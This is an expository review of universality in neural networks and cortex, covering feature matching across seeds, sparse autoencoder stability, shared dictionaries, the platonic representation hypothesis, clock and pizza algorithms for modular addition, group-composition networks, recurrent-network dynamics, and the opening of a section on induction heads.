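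In hierarchical temporal memory, a cell in a predictive state is already close to its firing threshold, so when the expected input arrives, it fires slightly before its neighbours and inhibits them. Bennett builds on this theory and adds a competition among superficial cells, much like the one Douglas and Martin proposed. The theories overlap, so confirming one mechanism would not necessarily rule out the others.

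Gaps in the wiring diagram give theorists further freedom. Bennett's diagram has question marks on some connections because experimenters have not verified them. If the data sets for cat V1 disagree about which cortical layers excite each other, a theorist can choose the version that suits the theory. Each theory also has to explain more than the recordings that inspired the original circuit. Bennett points out that people can easily repeat a sequence of letters spoken five seconds apart, but the synaptic changes used in earlier models occur over less than a tenth of a second. He therefore adds a circuit for working memory, which makes the theory more complete but gives experimenters more to test.

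To test such theories properly, researchers need to know both what cells respond to and how those same cells connect. For most of the past few decades, they had to infer one from the other or combine results from different animals. The MICrONS data provide both for a large number of cells, but so far only for visual areas in one mouse. The rule that similar cells tend to connect is useful, but it could be consistent with several theories.

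There may also be no single computation to find. Bennett limits the theory to sensory cortex because the frontal cortex differs most from it, and Horton and Adams reject the search for a common unit. If they are right, better data will lead to a good account of each area but not to agreement on what "the" circuit does.

Researchers agree most readily that the circuit performs very general functions, such as amplifying a weak input and adjusting its response to the surrounding activity. Beul and Hilgetag expect it can do this even in areas without a distinct cortical layer IV. But almost any computation on noisy signals could use amplification and control. Radios, hearing aids and telephone exchanges all contain amplifiers, and an engineer would still need to trace each machine's circuits to find out what it was for.

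## Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

Researchers can train an artificial network many times, changing only the seed, or random starting point. Because the resulting networks share their architecture and data, comparing them is a cleaner test of universality than comparing cortical areas is of the canonical microcircuit. The results suggest that separately trained networks represent much of the same information but often spread it across their neurons differently. Whether they have "the same features" therefore depends a lot on how one compares them.

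### Matching neurons and comparing spaces

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Neuron 12 in one network may play the same role as neuron 340 in another, so researchers have to find the matching pairs. They usually run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Correlation ignores scale, so two neurons have a correlation of 1 even if one is always twice as active as the other.

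The simplest way to pair neurons is to match each one with its most correlated neuron in the other network, even if several neurons share a partner. One-to-one assignment gives every neuron its own partner and maximizes the total correlation. This is stricter, but it can exaggerate differences between the networks. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, imagine one network that covers human faces with six neurons and another that uses five. Five pairs may match well, but the sixth neuron gets an almost unrelated partner, even though both networks cover the same faces.

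Other measures compare whole layers without pairing neurons. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

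The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY measures how a neuron in one network varies with a neuron in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The networks can have different numbers of neurons. Rotating one network's space, so that each new neuron is a mixture of the old ones, doesn't change the score.

Suppose network A has one neuron for size (1 for large, −1 for small) and one for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). The neurons in network B respond to the sum and the difference of these values.

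| Object | A₁ (size) | A₂ (colour) | B₁ = A₁ + A₂ | B₂ = A₁ − A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, red | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Large, blue | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Small, red | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Small, blue | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Every correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B is 0.71 or −0.71, so no neuron has an exact counterpart. But CKA is 1, because B's space is A's space flipped, rotated by 45 degrees and enlarged, and none of these changes affects the score. The average of B₁ and B₂ gives the size. In a larger network, each neuron in B could mix 100 neurons from A equally. The correlations would then fall to 0.1, and CKA could still be 1.

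If a feature can be a direction in activation space, both networks have a feature for size, but only A has a neuron for it. A researcher who had explained each of A's neurons could not apply those explanations to B without first finding the corresponding combinations of B's neurons.

### How few neurons recur

Li and colleagues trained four image networks from different seeds to accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other. In the first layer, the correlation between a neuron and its best match in another network ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some neurons had almost perfect counterparts and others had no close one. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks cover the same low-dimensional subspaces with different individual neurons.

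Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five copies of GPT-2 and 100 million tokens of text. When a neuron has tens of thousands of possible partners, one of them may correlate with it by chance. The team therefore took each neuron's best correlation with a neuron in another copy and subtracted its best correlation with random mixtures of that copy's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four copies, was more than 0.5.

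Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model passed (about 1.3%), compared with about 4% in the small model. The threshold was somewhat arbitrary, but the conditions favoured finding matches, since the copies shared their architecture and training data. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text.

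The follow-up *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that the share of universal neurons rose during training, from under 5% after 100,000 steps to nearly 6% after 300,000. Ablating these neurons changed the models' predictions, but ablating all the others, some 94% of the total, changed them very little. This result is surprising and needs an independent check before anyone concludes that only universal neurons matter.

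These low percentages are evidence against universal neurons, but not against universal features. If networks typically differ as A and B do, researchers should compare directions rather than individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to find those directions.

### Dictionaries that disagree about the same model

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that sparse autoencoder training was robust to the seed, based on two seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) examined the individual features. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model's activations, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed.

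Both dictionaries described the same space, so Paulo and Belrose could compare the features' directions without running any inputs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that reconstructs it. They matched features one-to-one between the dictionaries, separately for each type of direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

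By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared only 30%. The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

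Some of the unmatched features looked good. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description predicted well when it would be active. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

This complicates comparing two models by training a dictionary on each. If two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds share only 30% of their features, dictionaries trained on two different models might also share only 30%, even if the models represented everything identically. A low overlap between models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between seeds.

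### Is the model or the tool responsible?

These experiments held the model fixed, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. But a model's activations may have several equally good descriptions, in which case there would be no single correct dictionary for even a perfect tool to find.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Each dictionary had about 16,000 features, half as many as the Pythia dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries tend to agree more.

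Removing some of the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often, and their automatic descriptions were more likely to mention fragments of words. Although the individual directions of the unstable features differed between dictionaries, together they covered much the same region of the activation space.

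To see why autoencoders might learn different features in different runs, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features generic directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in almost every run. An individual feature learned for the plane reappeared in other runs only about a quarter of the time. An autoencoder trained on a real model could similarly find the right plane but divide it into different features each time, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim this explains every unstable feature.

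Most of the stable features disappeared when dictionaries were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which is good evidence that stable features reflect something the model learned. Automatic descriptions of the remaining features could still score highly, so a convincing description is not enough to show that a feature is real.

Most of these dictionaries kept a fixed number of features active for each input. An older design, which penalises total activity instead, left only 0.3% of features unstable at similar sparsity, but it explained 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations rather than 89%. Longer training also reduced instability, which levelled off at around 8% of features after 10 billion tokens.

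Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many language models a few enormous activations cause one direction to account for most of the variation, up to 99.9%. An autoencoder can represent this direction with a single feature or with several features whose errors cancel out. Training that penalises only reconstruction errors does not favour the single feature, so each run produces a different set. Ablating one of these features upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes that feature look important.

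In the five worst-affected models, an average of 44 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in another run. Among 50 features chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have lacked one. Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In affected models, the share of the top 50 features that had a counterpart in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

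The tool caused that part of the disagreement. Correcting it barely helped with the rest, and dictionaries still shared only 44% to 68% of their features. Delisle and Tan's results don't conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more. Across the whole dictionary, more important features had a weak tendency to recur more often, and the pattern reversed only at the very top of the importance ranking. That reversal is a problem for researchers who trace circuits, because they often select features from the top.

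Around half of the features recur across dictionaries even without better training, which can remove some of the remaining disagreement. For many of the other features, the model seems to determine a subspace but not which directions in it a dictionary should use. A researcher could still explain what the subspace represents, but shouldn't treat one dictionary's features as its only parts.

### One dictionary for several models

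Researchers can avoid matching dictionaries by training one on several models at once. A crosscoder runs the models on the same text, combines their activations into a single sparse list of features, and uses a separate decoder to reconstruct each model's activations from that list. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the objective, which for M models is to minimise

‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h_M − ĥ_M‖²

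Here h₁ contains the first model's activations and ĥ₁ is their reconstruction. Each reconstruction is commonly ĥₘ = Dₘz + bₘ, where z is the shared list of feature strengths, Dₘ contains the features' directions in model m, and bₘ is a constant. Training must also keep z sparse, for example by setting all but the largest strengths to zero.

Each feature has a direction in every model, and the length of that direction indicates how much the feature matters in that model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares two models with a ratio that is about 0.5 for a shared feature and close to 1 for a feature specific to the first model. The method of enforcing sparsity can distort this comparison. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, penalising total activity can make shared features appear to belong to one model.

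A crosscoder needs every model's activations to compute its feature list, z. A universal sparse autoencoder minimises the same sum of errors, but it computes z from the activations of one model, chosen at random for each training batch. Because z is trained to reconstruct the other models' activations too, the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, combined these ideas for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The models divide text into different tokens, so the team first matched up stretches that covered the same words. Apart from a small term that revives unused features, the training objective was

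loss = average error within a model + average error between models

The error between models measures how badly one model's feature strengths reconstruct another model's activations. The dictionary shared by all four models explained an average of 80.3% of the variation in each model's activations, while dictionaries trained on each model alone explained 83.1%. When features were selected separately for each model, a feature's strength was 1.8 times as correlated between models as it was when separate dictionaries were trained and their features matched afterwards. For features with clear descriptions, a single description covering all four models was about as accurate as one written for a single model.

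A shared dictionary may even work for a model it wasn't trained on. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained one on four models and then applied it to OLMo. On the same input, pairs of models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, and pairs that included OLMo shared about as many. But adapters had already translated each model's activations into a common space, which accounts for some of this agreement.

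A successful shared dictionary shows only that at least one set of features describes all the models well, which is consistent with two dictionaries for the same model disagreeing so much. In the small example, a dictionary for networks A and B could contain either size and colour or B's mixtures of the two. Either set would reconstruct both networks perfectly, and the seed might determine which one training found. The objective also rewards agreement between the models, which Ognev and colleagues acknowledge could raise some of their scores.

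A researcher who only wants to avoid describing thousands of features again for every model may not care whether another dictionary would have been just as good. That question matters much more to someone who believes the features are the models' units of computation.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one learns from images and another from text. It argues that fewer representations work well enough as a network has to handle more tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

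"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared networks mostly by their nearest neighbours. For each input, it found the *k* other inputs that one network represented most similarly, then measured how many of these were also among the *k* nearest in another network. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. On pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, language models that were better at predicting text also shared more neighbours with vision models.

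Huh and colleagues also cite model stitching experiments, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map. If the combined network performs well, the map has translated between the two networks' representations. In one such study, researchers joined a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and found that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

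Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not establish that features are universal. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis allows representations to differ by some transformation. A rotation, for example, leaves every input's neighbours unchanged but can change what every neuron responds to. The paper also notes that dictionary methods add the assumption that the shared representation is sparse.

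Other researchers have questioned how well the measurements support the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA can be high for unrelated networks. For two sets of independent random activations with *d* dimensions and *n* inputs, linear CKA is roughly

d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, the similarity score is about 0.5 even without any real similarity. Larger models tend to have more dimensions, so they would seem to converge even if they didn't. They also tend to have more layers, which gives researchers who report the best-matching pair of layers more chances to find a high score.

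Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and agreement about neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

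Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that image and text models converge even in this weaker sense. Earlier comparisons used the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. In such a small collection, the nearest items may not be very similar, so two models can agree on them only because no closer matches were available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Agreement about the nearest 1% of items stayed stable, which suggests that the models share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

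Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million items is a much harder test, so some decline is unsurprising. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of neighbours in the larger collections. This supports universality among models of the same kind, which a researcher would need to transfer explanations from one language model to another.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity scores like these can't determine what a representation is about. Olah and colleagues had given a similar warning about correlated neurons. To identify the meaning, researchers would need to test inputs that separate the possible meanings, or see how each network uses the information.

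### The same concepts in different layers

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) distinguishes whether two models represent the same concepts from whether they represent them in the same places. It compares two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and import statements.

For each construct, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it and 50 that used its keyword in another role, such as in a comment. Wilam then took the neurons that were active in all the prompts using the construct and measured what share were specific to the construct rather than the keyword. The two models ranked the constructs similarly by this share, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.

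The share peaked much later in Qwen than in DeepSeek. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, it peaked around layer 19 for Python and around layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32 layers, it peaked at layers 6 to 7 for both languages. Someone who studied loops in DeepSeek could reasonably look for a representation of loops in Qwen, but would probably miss the clearest signal by looking in the same layer.

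The study covers only two models, and its measure of agreement is indirect. Wilam finds that the share depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, so the similar rankings may partly reflect the programming languages rather than similarities in how the models work. The peaks also don't show where a model stores a concept, because simple classifiers could distinguish a construct from its bare keyword at every layer of Qwen with at least 97.6% accuracy. Wilam ran causal tests of the method only on Qwen with Python, where ablation clearly supported it for four constructs.

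### From shared features to shared circuits

Wilam calls the groups of neurons in this study "circuits", but the study did not trace the connections between them. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four things that networks might share: their outputs, the steps they use to compute those outputs, the information they represent, and the individual components that perform the computation. Most comparisons of features concern the information that networks represent.

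Two networks could have the same feature but compute it with different circuits. For example, both might have a feature for whether the sum of two numbers is even. One could add the numbers and look at the last digit, while the other could check whether both numbers are odd or both are even. The feature would be active on exactly the same inputs, and a shared dictionary would match it perfectly.

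Comparing earlier layers might reveal this, because only the first network needs to represent the sum. The more intermediate features two networks share, the fewer different circuits could connect those features. But a researcher would still have to check the connections, since a network can represent information it doesn't use for the task.

Networks can share a circuit without sharing neurons. If network A has separate neurons for size and colour, and each neuron in network B responds to a mixture of the two, their neurons will look different even if both networks carry out the same steps. The small number of universal neurons in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence against universal circuits.

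Shared features mainly save researchers from having to work out what the parts of a new model represent. Researchers can use them to guess where a familiar circuit might begin and end, but still have to check whether the steps in between are the same. A good test is to use the explanation of a circuit in one model to predict the effects of ablation or activation patching in another.

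## Do small networks trained on the same task find the same algorithm?

Two networks can represent the same information but process it in different steps. To compare the steps, researchers need networks they understand almost completely, and small networks trained on modular addition come closest. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks have a modulus of 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1.

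### Adding angles on a clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this, and later researchers named its method the clock algorithm. The network first turns each number into a point on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210. Adding the angles gives 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network then gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

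cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the two inputs, and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the clock. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, and the number opposite it, 9, scores −1.

The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, so it has to add angles indirectly, using a rule from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

This requires multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other, which attention can do.

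With a single circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than 2 and 4, which both score 0.87. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies, meaning different values of w. If a second circle puts neighbouring numbers 150 degrees apart, 2 and 4 score −0.87 there. When the network adds the scores from both circles, the correct answer has a total score of 2, and the next-highest total is 1.

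### Slicing a pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks start with the same circles but use a different algorithm. These networks take the midpoint between the two input points, which lies inside the circle. For 8 and 7, the midpoint is at 225 degrees. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it is at 45 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on the same line through the centre, so to find the sum, the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

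The pizza algorithm's score has an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 8 + 7, so the score is almost the same as the clock's. For 9 + 3, the inputs are on opposite sides of the clock, so the midpoint is at the centre and the factor is 0. Every candidate answer then scores 0, and the same happens for 10 + 4, which has a different answer.

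The network therefore needs other frequencies. On a circle that doubles all the angles, 9 and 3 land on the same point and the factor is 1. But 12 and 6 also coincide, so the network still can't distinguish between them as answers. No combination of frequencies would let the network solve 9 + 3 on a 12-hour clock. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, and a pair that gives a weak signal on one circle can give a stronger one on another.

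The pizza algorithm can use absolute values instead of multiplying the inputs. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Zhong and colleagues tested the two accounts by removing circles from trained networks. With one circle left, a pizza network answered 32.8% of sums correctly, and it failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. A clock network with three circles answered every sum correctly, and even with one circle its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs. This is good evidence that the two networks worked differently, because the extra factor in the pizza algorithm predicts which sums should fail.

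### What moves a network from one algorithm to the other

The clock network had ordinary attention, while the pizza network had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between these extremes, with a setting that ran from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention. Networks with low settings mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with high settings mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher setting. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, which favours the pizza.

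The clock and pizza algorithms also don't account for most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

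These results weaken the case for strong universality. The networks were trained on the same task and had nearly the same architecture, yet changing one setting changed the algorithm they learned. Language models from different companies differ in many more ways than these networks did.

### Combining shuffles

Modular addition is an example of group composition. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as some single operation in the set. The 120 ways to reorder five cards form a group, and so do the rotations of a clock hand by whole hours.

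Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such tasks. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, and tr adds the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is correct, undoing it returns everything to where it started, and the matrix for "no change" has the largest possible score. When the operations are rotations of a clock hand, the formula becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

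A group has several basic representations, and a network can use any combination of them. Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups and concluded that every network used their algorithm. But when they trained 50 networks on five-card shuffles, changing only the random seed, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. They saw this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. They still hoped for a "periodic table" of features like the one Olah and colleagues had suggested.

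In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup for shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which are sets of related shuffles, such as all those that move the fifth card to first place. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

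A neuron can help determine whether two shuffles in a row will move the fifth card to first place. The first shuffle moves that card to an intermediate place and adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input, depending on the place. The second shuffle moves a card from some place to the front and adds the opposite of that place's number. The two contributions cancel only if the places match, which means that the fifth card ends up first. Any other total is evidence against that outcome. Checks like this for all 25 combinations of starting and final place are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

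ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a single neuron misses some of the evidence. If this account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the networks, even though they were trained with ReLU. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks, the networks kept their perfect accuracy and assigned higher probability to the right answers. They also argued that most of the evidence that the networks use matrix multiplication would look the same if the networks used cosets instead.

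### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both teams had found part of the answer. In the networks they studied, the matrices only rearrange a small set of vectors. For five-card shuffles, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. A neuron's weights come from applying the matrices to one of these vectors, which is why Chughtai and colleagues found traces of representations. Shuffles that send the vector to the same place give the same weight, which is why Stander and colleagues found cosets.

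This account also explains some of the variation between seeds. Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the common one needs at least five vectors and 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons. Which one a network learns still varies from seed to seed.

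To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about a network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the correct answer's lead in score over its closest rival in the idealised network, and a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must also give the correct answer.

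Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the exact accuracy of such a small network and requires no understanding of it, so a proof is evidence of understanding only if it takes less work. Wu and colleagues' proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, while trying every pair took 2.2 seconds. The proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, but almost nothing for roughly half. A similar proof based only on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

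A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since the program may have used limits that were too cautious. Wu and colleagues therefore examined the networks whose proofs had failed, and found that many did depart from the explanation. Some were missing neurons that the full circuit needs. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not be using the coset algorithm and got similar results, which shows that an intervention can come out as predicted even when the explanation is wrong.

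All 100 networks had the properties the two earlier teams reported. A researcher who looked only for representations or cosets could have concluded that every network used the same algorithm. The more detailed account, which could guarantee the answers, covered only about half of the networks.

### One algorithm behind the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one more abstract algorithm. It compares them to versions of a standard search procedure written with different data structures, which follow the same steps even if their machine code is very different.

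Their algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large problem about remainders into smaller ones. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Many numbers meet one of these conditions, but only 10 meets both. This works because 91 is 7 × 13, whereas a prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use.

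In the approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together on its circle. Different frequencies produce different groups, and only the correct answer fits all of them well. McCracken and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained with several moduli followed this pattern. When the modulus was 66, which does have smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that match those factors.

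McCracken and colleagues also tested networks with one to four layers. In both clock and pizza networks, the input to nearly every first-layer neuron was close to the sum of two waves, one for each number. They could often replace neurons with these formulas without reducing the network's accuracy.

This is real evidence that the networks share something, but the definition is very broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response fits it, so their evidence mostly shows that the neurons have such responses. The predicted number of frequencies is also wrong for networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings. These networks learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

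In a follow-up from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally in trained networks. They examined the shape formed by the inputs to all first-layer neurons that share a frequency. The shape was nearly the same flat disc in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks with ordinary or constant attention also closely resembled each other.

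When a network with a different architecture received the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors together, its neurons formed a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universality, because flattening the torus in a particular way produces the disc. Other researchers might reasonably call the torus and the disc different solutions to the same problem.

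Their own measurements also show that clock and pizza networks differ. One of Zhong and colleagues' original tests, which measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way, still separated networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention quite well, though not in every case. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also responded directly to the sum of the inputs. Perhaps the two kinds of network begin in much the same way, but attention changes the later calculation enough to affect which sums are fragile.

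### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Neuroscientists often train such networks on simple tasks and compare them with brain recordings. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures and varying the size, activation function, training settings and seed.

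In one task, the network received three streams of occasional pulses, each either +1 or −1, and had to store the latest pulse in each stream, which gives eight possible combinations. A typical network had eight stable states, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube, and stayed in one until a new pulse arrived. Unstable states between the corners directed the network toward the appropriate one.

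Maheswaranathan and colleagues first compared the networks geometrically, using CKA and a related measure, and found that they grouped by architecture and activation function. In some comparisons, a trained network resembled an untrained one of the same architecture more than it resembled a trained network of a different architecture. They then compared only which states were stable and how the networks moved between them, ignoring distances and angles. On this measure, all the architectures were very similar.

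The agreement is slightly less impressive than it sounds. For the memory task, the team excluded networks that did not have the most common number of stable and unstable states, although these were fewer than 10% of the total. The task also requires at least eight distinguishable states, so it is not surprising that the networks have them. The shared pattern of unstable states and transitions is more informative because it is less directly determined by the task.

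### The level needed to predict errors

Much of the disagreement about these networks arises because researchers describe them at different levels, and they also have to choose a level for any formal test of whether two models share an interpretation. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical details of how it runs. McCracken and colleagues place their shared algorithm at the first level. Networks trained on the same task will almost inevitably match at that level, so the value of the description depends on how much an investigator can do with it.

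A description of a network's algorithm can help predict which inputs will cause errors. For modular addition, more detailed descriptions allow more precise predictions but apply to fewer networks.

| What the investigator knows | Networks it applies to | Errors it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The network combines several frequencies | Clocks, pizzas and several other designs | More errors if frequencies are removed |
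| The network is a pizza | Mostly those with weak attention | Errors that depend on the difference between the inputs |
| The network's exact frequencies | Varies between seeds | Which differences cause trouble |
| The weights, with a compact proof | One network | A guaranteed limit on how many errors there are |

Zhong and colleagues' pizza network shows how much it helps to use several frequencies. On its three main circles, consecutive numbers sit 17, 3 and 44 places apart, out of 59 places. According to the formula, the first circle gives almost no signal when the inputs differ by 26, the second when they differ by 10, and the third when they differ by 2. But inputs that differ by 26 still get 53% of the full signal from the second circle and 34% from the third. An investigator could use these weak points to predict what happens if a circle is damaged.

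An investigator who knew only that the network combines several frequencies could not predict any of this. Someone who had studied another pizza network would know that certain differences cause trouble, but would have to measure the new network's frequencies to find out which. Even weak universality helps here, because measuring the frequencies is far less work than discovering the pizza algorithm from scratch.

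This saves work only if the investigator recognises the algorithm correctly. An investigator who mistook the pizza algorithm for the clock algorithm would expect the difference between the inputs not to matter. Ordinary testing might not reveal the mistake, because both kinds of network can answer every sum correctly. It would show up only when the network was weakened, for example by removing a circle.

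The recurrent networks may have a similar limit. Their shared pattern of stable states suggests what an error would look like, such as moving to the wrong corner of the cube or failing to leave the old one. The strength of disturbance needed to cause such an error probably depends on the distances between states, which the shared description leaves out.

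## Do language models of different families share circuits?

Researchers have found one circuit, which copies text that has appeared before, in a wide range of language models. These models come from different families, each a series that one organisation has trained in several sizes, such as Pythia or Qwen. Such similarity is not guaranteed, because changing just one setting can lead a small network to a different algorithm for modular addition. Language models from different families differ in many more ways, including their training data, how they split text into tokens and sometimes their architecture.

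### How an induction head works

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again. For example, a model might split "The Dursleys", a name that appears several times in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, into "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". If the name has already appeared once and the text reaches "The Durs" again, the head finds the earlier "urs" and predicts "leys".

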